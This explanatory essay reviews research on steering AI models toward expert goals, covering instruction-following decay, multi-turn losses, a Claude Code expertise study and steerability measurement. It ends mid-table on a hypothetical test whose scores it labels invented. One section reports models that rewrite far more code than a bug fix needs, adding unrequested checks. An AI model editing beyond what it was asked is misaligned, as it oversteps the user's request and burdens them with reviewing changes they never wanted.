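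The side-effect share also overstates side effects when a request covers several properties. Suppose a user asks for equal increases in formality and length, and the model makes the text exactly as formal as requested but doesn't change its length or anything else. The formula gives 0.71 even though there were no side effects, because the text moved in a different direction from the request as a whole. Each request in the main test covered three changes, so the high figures mix real side effects with requests the model only partly fulfilled. Better evidence of side effects is that formality rose when the prompt mentioned only difficulty.

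Still, the test rules out tacit knowledge as the explanation, because the program that wrote the prompts had an explicit goal. The test doesn't measure how much of a real expert's difficulty comes from the model. Studies in which people steer toward a target they can see come closer to measuring that.

### Side effects in newer models

Later evidence on side effects, covering 2026 models, comes from code repair. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair, which never touched more than two lines. They then measured how much more of the function each model changed than that repair required.

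Many strong models rewrote far more than they needed to. To fix one bug that needed a single changed line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly checks and data cleaning that no test required. GPT-5.5, on a high reasoning setting, repaired 82% of the functions but did over four times as much excess editing as Claude Opus 4.7. Zhu and colleagues audited 100 of the heaviest rewrites. Of the cases they could decide, they judged the extra changes unnecessary in 82% and the rest to be valid alternative repairs.

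The basic prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function", which doesn't forbid extra changes and might invite them. So these rewrites show the models' default behavior rather than a failure to follow instructions. When a second prompt asked the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible", average excess editing fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 model settings. The models also repaired slightly more of the functions.

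Neither model size nor reasoning reliably reduced excess editing. Within one family of Qwen models, the largest model had more excess editing than the second-largest. Reasoning made some models' repairs smaller and others' larger. The training reward mattered more. A small model's excess was 0.189 when Zhu and colleagues rewarded it only for repairs that worked, and 0.050 when they also penalised needless changes.

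### The pull toward the typical

These departures tend to be toward what is common, probably in part because of how developers train models. A model first learns to predict text, and in most text, difficult writing is also formal. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer a balanced clause to a one-sided one. A model trained only to win such comparisons does best by always writing the balanced clause, so the one-sided clause disappears from its default output even though nobody judged it wrong. An expert with an unusual client may well want the one-sided clause that the other 40 raters preferred.

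If the explanation from ratings is right, different models should give similar answers to open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 such requests to a range of models. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different families gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes sharing long phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same pattern across 23 models and 13 languages but notes that the cause remains unclear, so that explanation is plausible but not established.

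The sameness may also be smaller than it looked. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same prompt will have a lot in common. The 2025 study treated a similarity score above 0.8 as convergence, but between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. The study's own pairs did so two to three times as often, so some sameness is left to explain. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real, and they found that prompting reliably made answers more varied.

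Anthropic has written prompts of this kind for its own model, Claude. *Frontend Design*, a set of add-on instructions for building web pages, steers Claude away from "generic system fonts, predictable purple gradients, and cookie-cutter components". It also has Claude decide on a purpose, an audience and a visual style before writing code. Users have installed it more than 1.1 million times, which suggests that many wanted something other than the default, though it doesn't show how well the instructions work.

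The add-on also introduces its own style, including asymmetric layouts, unexpected font pairings and prominent animation. A designer who wants a quiet page for a bank might have to steer the model away from those instead. Some experts write their own rule files for the same purpose.

### When instructions pile up

Adding an instruction can correct an unwanted default, but it also gives the model another instruction to miss. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that models followed single instructions well but satisfied all of them together less often as the number grew. Part of this decline follows from probability. If a model follows each instruction 99% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will follow all of 10 instructions in 90% of answers and all of 80 in 45%.

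The measured fall is steeper. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as a set number of paragraphs, an exact closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule, and the table gives the share of essays that followed them all.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
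| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

If misses were independent, Claude Sonnet 5 would have broken about 0.6% of its rules when it had 10 and about 3.5% when it had 40. So extra rules seem to make the model more likely to break each one, as well as giving it more chances to fail. Part of the drop in compliance may be because so many required words are hard to fit into a short essay.

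A test by Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, seems to count against this view. Arize repeated the experiment in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, which asked models to work a list of required words into a business report. In the original, the best of 20 models included 68% of 500 words. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of the words on a list of 5,000.

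The two results are compatible because Arize counted the share of words that appeared, while Eliav counted only flawless essays. Including 99% of 5,000 words still leaves 50 missing. Which measure matters depends on the work. A report can do without a keyword, but a contract that meets 99 of 100 requirements may be useless if the missing one is the exception for fraud. Arize also concedes that including words is only one kind of instruction. It is easy to check off, unlike a tone that has to hold throughout a clause.

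Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews tests with more realistic demands. In one, experts wrote the conversations and up to 20 criteria for each. The best model, GPT-5, met every criterion in about 78% of the conversations. The review also casts doubt on some published scores. In a study with ten instructions per prompt, a language model acting as judge passed 66% of answers as fully compliant, while a program passed 21%. A 2026 study found that repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%, so in those cases the models had lost track of instructions they were able to follow.

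### When the conversation runs on

Models comply even less when requirements arrive one correction at a time, as an expert's usually do. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations using rules from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns or a demand for snarky replies. With one rule, average compliance across 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the three arrived one after another. In that last condition, compliance fell by 40% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The other ten were open models, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

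Canaverde and colleagues left out any rule that models tend to follow without being told. That suits this question, because an expert mostly needs instructions where the model's default is wrong. But the researchers also left out rules that their automated judges disagreed on, such as a request for a "creative" response, and much of what the lawyer wants would fall into that group.

The 39% drop in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* occurred when models received facts in pieces. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026) divides that drop into a small loss of aptitude and a large rise in unreliability. The models could still do the tasks, but their results varied much more between attempts. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* covers a follow-up by the same team, in which the drop was 33% on newer models and some lost only 10% to 20% on Python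 tasks.

The models' own earlier replies cause part of the loss. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the mathematics conversations with those replies deleted, and performance partly recovered. The users' messages were the same in both versions, so that part of the loss can't come from how the users stated the problem.

Training can remove much of the remaining drop in performance, at least in small models. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher received the whole task in a single message, and the student received it in pieces and learned to answer as the teacher did. After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance when the task came in pieces.

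Liu and colleagues, who blame a breakdown between user and model, also recovered much of the loss, but without retraining the model that did the task. They added a second system that used records of past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions for the model. Their result fits the first view as well as the second because clearer wording helped, although software supplied that wording.

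Users can do something similar by hand. The paper that reported the 39% figure recommends asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and starting a new chat from the summary. The lawyer's new chat would then contain the separate cap for data breaches and the exception for fraud, but none of the rejected drafts. The model would still have only "less aggressive" as guidance on tone.

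## Third view: expertise makes steering easier

On the third view, the lawyer is better placed than almost anyone to get the clause she wants, because she can name the terms she needs and spot mistakes in a draft. If she still needs four drafts, that may only be because she asks for more than the clinic manager does, and she should need fewer as models improve.

### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

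The largest study supporting this view is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's models read files, edit code and run commands at a user's request. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude itself read and rated the transcripts.

The study rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. Because the rating is specific to the task, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python still counts as an expert if he can say exactly which reconciliation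 rules a script must enforce and spots the case it gets wrong.

Claude also judged whether each user had achieved her goal. For a "verified success", the transcript also had to contain at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change to the code) or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic left out sessions with no clear goal. It then compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work on the same subject and had a similar estimated value. It also separated users in software jobs from everyone else.

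Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices reached at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the other users did so in 91% to 92%. Expertise also helped in troubled sessions, which showed clear evidence of failure such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user. Novices reached verified success in 4% of these sessions, and experts in 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

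Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, and an expert prompt to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap reflects differences in what people were working on and when. After controlling for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale added 9% to the number of actions. That comes to about 40% over four steps, compared with 140% in the raw figures. Claude took the most actions per prompt, about 16, when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself, so a long run of actions isn't a sure sign of good steering.

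A background in programming made only a modest difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Both groups improved over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. These results fit the claim that the struggle is shrinking, although changes in who used the tool, and for what, could explain some of the trends.

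### What Tao could say in a short message

In *LLMs reward expertise* (2026), Sean Goedecke, a software engineer at GitHub, gives an account of how expertise helps. His main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's July 2026 conversation with ChatGPT about the Jacobian conjecture.

The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The conjecture is that any such map that is reversible close to every point is reversible as a whole. Someone using Anthropic's Fable model had just found a counterexample in three dimensions. Its formulas fit on three lines, and a short calculation confirms that the map is reversible close to every point but sends three points to the same place.

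Tao wanted to understand why the counterexample works. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he says the formula looks like a massive miracle because 1,299 coefficients all have to cancel, and he sets out to explain it with as few miracles as possible and relatively little algebraic geometry. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The rest of the post reduces this multiplication to a map between three-dimensional spaces that keeps that property.

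Goedecke points out that Tao's messages were short and that he responded to the gist of an answer instead of going through it point by point. Tao made several of the leaps himself and almost never took the model's advice about where to go next. When an answer looked wrong, he wrote things like "this looks more complex than I was hoping for" instead of contradicting it directly. Goedecke says that he couldn't have got as far himself, even with unlimited use of the same model, and that copying Tao's manner wouldn't help. A person needs some idea of how simple an answer ought to be before they can say that it is too complex.

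Goedecke also noticed that ChatGPT answered Tao far more concisely than it answers his own mathematics questions. He thinks Tao's way of writing prompted the model to respond as it would to a mathematician. If so, an expert can change many of a model's defaults without explicit instructions. The lawyer might benefit similarly from writing to the model as she would to another lawyer.

Tao's remark about complexity is no more precise than the lawyer's "less aggressive", so precise wording can't be the whole explanation. Tao could follow a vague complaint with a specific mathematical suggestion, but the lawyer couldn't do the same for tone. The model could also look for a shorter argument and check that it still held, but it had no comparable way to check whether the vendor's counsel would take offence.

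Even Tao didn't get everything he wanted from ChatGPT. He asked it for a coordinate-free geometric explanation of a remaining miracle, but in his post he verifies that step with coordinates and concedes that he does not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation". Perhaps neither the model nor anyone else could have produced one at the time, in which case steering was not the problem.

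The evidence is one conversation with one of the world's best mathematicians, and Goedecke is guessing about what he could have achieved himself. In a better test, a layman would give the model Tao's stated aim in a single prompt, and mathematicians would compare the resulting explanation with Tao's. Some readers objected that OpenAI had obtained new mathematics with inexpert prompts. When O'Reilly republished the essay, Goedecke replied that OpenAI's own mathematicians had checked and filtered the results. On that account, expertise matters for selecting results rather than for prompting. A proof also has a definite goal, which anyone can copy into a prompt. Tao's steering had more to contribute because whether an explanation contains too many miracles is a matter of judgement.

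### What the Claude Code ratings miss

The expertise rating in the Claude Code study counts precise directions as a sign of expertise, so it favours people who can already put their goals into words. A lawyer with thirty years' experience who writes "less aggressive" and, two drafts later, "still not right" could look less expert on the transcript than a junior colleague who lists five terms. The study may therefore have counted some struggling experts as intermediates or novices. Part of its finding is that people who say precisely what they want tend to get it, which someone who blames unstated goals would also expect. Some of that precision doesn't require expertise, since 40 minutes' practice in writing requirements helped people who were new to prompting.

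Because both ratings came from the same transcript, success may also have affected the expertise rating. When a session goes smoothly, Claude has little reason to correct the user, so she looks more expert. The comparison of troubled sessions also has a weakness. An expert's session may count as troubled because she objected to a subtle flaw in a draft that a novice would have accepted. If experts' troubles are milder on average, experts will recover more often even if they steer no better.

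The study uses tests, commits and thanks as signs of success, but none of them directly shows whether the result matched what the user had in mind. A programmer might commit a change that works, dislike how Claude wrote it, and rewrite it the next day. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone went on to use the code. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, but Anthropic suggests that they may simply be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. The study also has no comparison with people working without AI, unlike the trials of experienced developers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

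Most of the gain in verified success came between novice and intermediate, with little after that. Anthropic interprets this to mean that a working grasp of a subject brings most of the benefit. The measure may also have a ceiling, because some sessions produce no test or commit however well they go, and partial success was already above 90%. Or experts may steer better but want more, including things they don't state. An expert who is unhappy with a working result is less likely to commit it or say thank you, which could cancel out part of her advantage.

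Researchers could separate the last two explanations by asking users to rate how well each result matched what they wanted, then tracking how much of it they rewrote. If the measure has a ceiling, experts should be satisfied and leave the results alone, and harder tasks should reveal a wider gap between experts and intermediates. If experts don't state part of their goal, they should keep rewriting code that passes every test, and they should gain more than intermediates from a pre-session interview that helps them write out what they want.

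### Better results, further from the target

An expert can get a better result than a novice and still end up further from her own target than the novice is from his. Suppose the clinic manager has three requirements for the liability clause and the lawyer has 20, including his three. Both use the same model, and each requirement counts equally.

| | Manager's clause | Lawyer's clause |
|---|---|---|
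| Meets the manager's requirements | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Meets the lawyer's requirements | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

By the lawyer's standard, her clause is almost twice as good as his, so expertise clearly helped. But he would rate the model higher on how well it followed his wishes, because his clause has everything he wanted and hers is missing five of her requirements.

In the same example, a rating based on the transcript can overstate how well the model did. Suppose the lawyer stated 14 of her 20 requirements, and the model met 13 of those plus two unstated ones that it guessed. A rater who saw only the conversation would count 13 out of 14, or 93%, and call the session a success, but the clause meets 15 of her 20 requirements, or 75%.

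Improvements in the model could help the manager more than the lawyer. With better guesses from the model, his clause might meet 14 of the lawyer's requirements instead of eight, without any effort from him, while hers might meet 17 instead of 15. Her expertise would then give her a smaller advantage, and her clause would be closer to her target, but she would still be less satisfied than he is.

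Goedecke takes a similar view. He argues that the human is the bottleneck in many tasks because the hard part is telling the model exactly what kind of solution she wants. An expert does that better than a layman, but she also has more requirements to explain.

### Whether models pick up expert judgement

Experts would have to explain less if models could infer their standards. Anthropic notes that if expertise began to help users less, this would suggest models were starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested one kind of expert judgement directly in *TASTE*, by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

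Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with it 77% of the time.

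The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, but only 48% when it reasoned little before answering, so more reasoning seems to have helped. The other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest at general tasks, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little.

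The models saw the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. They still gave the question too much weight when both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, so it must have got most of the other 18 wrong. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A model helping the lawyer might make the same error and choose the clause that best fits the words "less aggressive" over the one that protects her client.

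Baig and colleagues also showed models some of the researchers' earlier judgements, which helped only some of the models. The models' explanations suggest that they often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning to judge proposals better.

The experts' standard was unsteady, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. In discussion, they found that some disagreements came from different expectations about whether a technique would work, and others from how much weight someone gave to importance, tractability or novelty. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. A model might do better at learning one person's standards than at predicting a group that agrees this little. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* was also posted, argued that neither the researchers nor Fable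 5 had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little before answering and couldn't search the web.

Newer models did not clearly do better. Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 and still scored near chance, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to come automatically with general ability. The result may not carry over to contracts, because AI safety is a young field with few settled standards, while lawyers have left a vast written record of which clauses they accepted and which they struck out.

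## Measuring steerability apart from ability

When the lawyer's fourth draft is still wrong, she can't tell whether the model is unable to write the clause she wants or she has failed to get the model to write it. A more capable model would help with the first problem, and a better way of guiding the model would help with the second. Most studies can't be used to separate the two problems either, because they record only the quality of the final result.

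Vafa and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts. Suppose the lawyer could put a value on any clause. Let A be the value of the best clause anyone could write for her, B the value of the best clause the model can produce, and C the value of the one she obtained. Subtracting B and adding it back gives:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

A − B is the producibility gap, and B − C is the steerability gap. Neither can be negative, because anything the model can write is something somebody could write, and the clause the lawyer gets from the model is one it can write.

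Suppose a perfect clause scores 10 out of 10, the best clause the model can write scores 9, and the clause she gets from it scores 5. Of the 5 points she is missing, 1 comes from the model's limits and 4 come from steering. If a new model's best clause scores 9.5 and she still gets a 5, her steerability gap grows from 4 to 4.5, although she is no worse off. A widening gap can therefore simply mean that the model has improved faster than people's ability to use it.

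### Reproducing the model's own output

Measuring the steerability gap directly would require knowing exactly what the user wants and the best output the model could produce for that goal. Users often can't say what they want, and nobody can search through everything a model might write.

Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling an output from a model and asking a person to get the same model to produce it again. The sampled output is the goal, so the researchers know what the person is aiming for. The model has already produced it, so the producibility gap is zero. Any distance between the goal and the person's result is the steerability gap.

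They ran this test on ten image models, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. A model made each of 554 goal images from a random caption. Crowd workers saw the image but not the caption, and had five attempts to write a prompt that would reproduce it, seeing the result after each one. Other crowd workers then rated how satisfied they would be with each result if they had wanted the goal image. These raters were unsatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

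Some of the difficulty comes from the models' responses. Raters also judged whether each prompt better described the goal image or the image it produced. The prompt better described the goal in 54% of first attempts and 62% of fifth attempts. This supports the view that models depart from what people state, although a prompt can describe the goal better than it describes the output and still leave out a lot.

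Part of the gap is also due to chance. These models start from random noise, which depends on a number called a seed, so even the original caption would produce a different picture with a new seed. When the researchers restricted one model to a single seed, people got closer to their goals, but the model became worse at matching images from other models. Letting people choose the seed made no significant difference, presumably because they had no way of knowing which one to choose.

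### How much of the improvement was luck

People's best attempts were 23% closer to the goal than their first attempts, as measured by DreamSim, a program that scores how similar two images look. This could mean that people learned how to steer the model, or only that the best of five attempts is usually better than the first.

Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 of the first prompts and asked it to write four variations of each that added detail. GPT-4o saw neither the goal nor the image that the first prompt had produced. The best of its variations still achieved 52% of the improvement that people made with the same number of attempts, and the best of 20 achieved 87%.

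The comparison may be a little unfair to the human users, because GPT-4o had instructions to add detail, which could improve a short prompt even without luck. But it still shows that improvement over several drafts is weak evidence of steering, since the lawyer might like her fourth draft best only because she had four to choose from.

### Headlines

Vafa and colleagues also tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a smaller study with 118 headlines. A model rewrote a news headline in a particular style, and participants tried to get it to produce the same rewrite. They could see both versions but couldn't use words that appeared only in the rewrite, which prevented them from telling the model to repeat it.

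Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 47% of cases, which is no better than chance.

One participant started from the headline "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night" and had to reach "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The first prompt asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the model's answer ended in "Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination", which was fairly close to the target. The participant then asked it to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice, apparently to hint at the forbidden word "Sopranos", and the next three headlines were about high notes. Each new prompt kept all the earlier instructions and added another. The fifth attempt was "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character".

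The rules of the test caused much of this, though it looks like the lawyer's experience. Outside the experiment, the participant would have typed "mention *The Sopranos*".

### Choosing instead of rewriting

If the first view is right, choosing should work better than describing. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 500 participants and Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image model. Everyone began with a written prompt. Some then rewrote it as before. Others saw two variations of their current image each round and could switch to one or keep what they had.

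The researchers produced the variations in two ways. One method changed the image at random, and the other used reinforcement learning to set the size of the changes in each round, depending on whether the person had accepted the last suggestion. The table gives the average gain in DreamSim similarity to the goal from the first image to the last, and the share of people whose last image was closer to the goal than their first. The tile patterns are abstract geometric designs, which the researchers chose because they are hard to describe.

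| Method | Gain, varied images | Improved | Gain, tile patterns | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing, random changes | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing, trained changes | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

Choosing among trained changes produced more than twice as much improvement as rewriting. The design offered only two options per round and no chance to correct the original prompt, so a less restrictive design might do better.

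The size of the effect is less certain. The gain from rewriting was small and imprecise (0.025, with a standard error of 0.010), so the true ratio could be well below or above two. Rewriting also works better with newer models. In the main study, average similarity rose from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth, about as much as trained choosing gained on the old model. Choosing is also slower for text, since comparing two liability clauses takes several minutes rather than the second it takes to compare two pictures.

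### What the reproduction test leaves out

The participants were crowd workers with no stake in the result. Experts could do better on the same targets, because a photographer might have named the lens and the lighting, and an editor the headline's style.

Participants could also see the goal and didn't have to work out what they wanted, so the test doesn't cover goals that form during the work. It can still detect difficulty with wording, because people struggled to describe images they could see. The headline results are harder to interpret because the ban on the target's words blocks the phrases an expert would use first.

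The test is strict because only one output counts as perfect, whereas the lawyer would accept many different clauses. It is also lenient because the goals are outputs the model readily produces, while an expert with an unusual client may want something it rarely writes.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and no published study appears to have repeated the main test on 2026 language models. *The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025), a master's thesis, reports the same framework and benchmark, so it isn't an independent replication.

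### Giving novices and skilled users the same target

The closest later test is *AtelierEval* (2026), which covers images only. In one part, 24 novices and 24 skilled users had one attempt to write a prompt that would reproduce a target image, without seeing the result. The targets included photographs and drawings as well as AI images, so a model might not be able to produce them. To check, two experts each had to generate an image that met every item on a checklist of 10 to 20 features.

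The researchers checked the prompts and the images separately. The table shows the percentage of checklist items that each group's prompts specified and the percentage that the resulting images contained. The image scores use the best of four images per prompt. The table also includes Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote its own prompts from the target.

| Who wrote the prompt | In the prompt | In GPT-Image-1's image | In Flux Pro's image |
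|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40.4% | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| Skilled users | 71.3% | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 77.5% | 57.3% |

Given the same target, skilled users got much closer to it than novices did, which supports the view that expertise makes steering easier. Their advantage came largely from describing more of what they saw. It also depended on the model, since Flux Pro failed to render much of what they specified. Some of that failure may reflect the model's ability rather than its steerability, because the experts had to reproduce each target only once, not on every model.

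The skill here is prompting image models, which differs from a lawyer's knowledge of contracts. Gemini's results suggest that a model can write much of the prompt when it is given the target, but the lawyer has no finished clause to give it.

### Splitting the gain from a better model

An earlier experiment, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), used stock images as targets. The models may have been unable to produce some of these images, so the final scores reflect both the models' ability and the users' steering. But the experiment offers another way to separate the model's contribution from the user's.

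In December 2023, 1,893 people each made at least ten attempts to copy an image with either DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3. People using DALL-E 3 got closer. The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 and found that the better model accounted for 51% of the gain when the prompts stayed the same. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts once they saw what the new model could do.

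A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 automatically rewrote their prompts, and the rewriting removed 58% of the gain. Blind rewriting succeeded in another study, but those researchers kept only the best of several variations, while Jahani and colleagues averaged over the images each prompt produced. Rewriting without knowing the goal seems to help mainly when someone can pick out the good results.

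### Which outputs a conversation can reach

In *GENCTRL*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use control theory, the mathematics of guiding systems such as robots, to estimate what a user can get from a model at all. They treat the user's messages as inputs and measure one property of each reply, such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A level of formality is reachable from a given opening if some series of messages leads to it within a set number of turns. The model is controllable over a range if users can reach every level in that range from nearly any opening.

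Nobody can try every message, so the method relies on sampling. It divides the scale into N bins and ignores any bin that conversations hit with a probability below p. For any other bin, the chance that m random conversations all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of the N bins is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping that below a chosen risk δ requires:

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

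The method also requires at least as many conversations as bins. With ten bins and both p and δ set to 5%, it needs 104 conversations. If none lands in a particular bin, the researchers can be 95% confident that such conversations land there less than 5% of the time.

To test controllability, they repeat this from many random openings and keep only the levels they reached from all of them. The formality experiment used 61 openings with 204 conversations each. A level that couldn't be reached from a tenth of openings would have had only about a 0.2% chance of being kept.

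In the experiment, three small language models were asked to write a story at a given level of formality. After each miss, an automatic message stated whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. None of the models covered the whole scale within five turns. When the first message also contained five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, and SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it.

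A model can cover the whole scale and still miss the level the user asked for. Qwen and Gemma often overshot, even though the feedback gave the exact size of their error. Larger Qwen models did better, but without examples even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random. The goal was a number in the prompt, so difficulty in stating it can't explain these errors. The errors may be much smaller in the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable.

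Results varied a lot between tasks. Gemma was almost perfect at producing strings of a requested length. The best image model was typically off by about 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20.

The guarantees apply only to the kinds of messages the researchers sampled. Someone who writes better messages might easily reach a level that the automatic feedback never reached, so the method measures ability under one way of talking to the model. It also needs far more conversations when a goal has many parts. Twenty yes-or-no requirements for a clause have over a million combinations, and checking them all would take at least that many conversations.

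A cruder version would be practical for the lawyer. If she sorts drafts only into acceptable and unacceptable, there are two bins, and the formula requires 72 drafts at the same settings. If she rejects all 72, she can be fairly confident that her way of prompting rarely produces an acceptable clause, but she still wouldn't know whether a different prompt would produce one more often.

### What simulated users can stand in for

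Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a simulated user, a language model that receives a hidden goal and plays the human. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The assistant in the main comparison was GPT-5.2.

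The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and succeeded in 77.8% of tasks with the most favourable one. Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once and to stay polite when the assistant made a mistake. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. *SimulatorArena* (2025) also found simulated users too wordy and polite, and *TRACER* (2026) notes that real customers reveal information bit by bit.

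Simulators' ratings of the experience also matched people's poorly. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant as more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The benchmark's automatic check, which tests whether the database ended up in the right state, matched people's judgments little better. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

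More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users, and it wasn't easy to make a model more realistic with a prompt. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score for resembling them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulated users can make a test easier or harder, depending on how researchers design them. The passive ones in the experiments that fed models a task in pieces may have made those tests harder. The choice of simulator also matters for training, because developers train assistants on simulated conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how that choice affects the assistant's ability to work with people.

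The bigger problem for tacit goals is that someone has already written down what the simulated user wants, so the goal is neither hard to put into words nor still forming. Even the people in the customer-service study were following written instructions, so we would learn little about a lawyer who knows the right clause only when she sees it, even from a simulator that matched them perfectly.

Simulators are more useful when the goal is explicit or the user's role is narrow. They can show whether a model keeps track of requirements that arrive one at a time. Vafa and colleagues trained their image suggestions with a simulator that picked whichever image was closest to the goal, and the method then worked with real people. For benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to rank assistants first, then checking whether the ranking holds with people on a smaller set of tasks.

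### A test with real experts

A test closer to the lawyer's situation would use her own past work as the target. Researchers would choose a clause she drafted a few years ago and hide it from her and the model. She would get her old notes on the client and the vendor, and try to produce a clause that does the same job. Judges would score each result from 0 to 10 on how well it could replace the original, without knowing how it was produced.

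The test would compare four clauses for each deal. The model writes the first from whatever prompts the lawyer chooses. It writes the second from a checklist of her requirements, which an interviewer who hasn't seen the original clause draws out of her. The third is the best of several hundred drafts the model writes from varied prompts, including the checklist. The fourth is the original. All the scores below are invented.

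| Clause | Invented score | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Free prompting | 5.0 | |
| Checklist from an interview | 7.0 | 2.0, loss in stating the goal |
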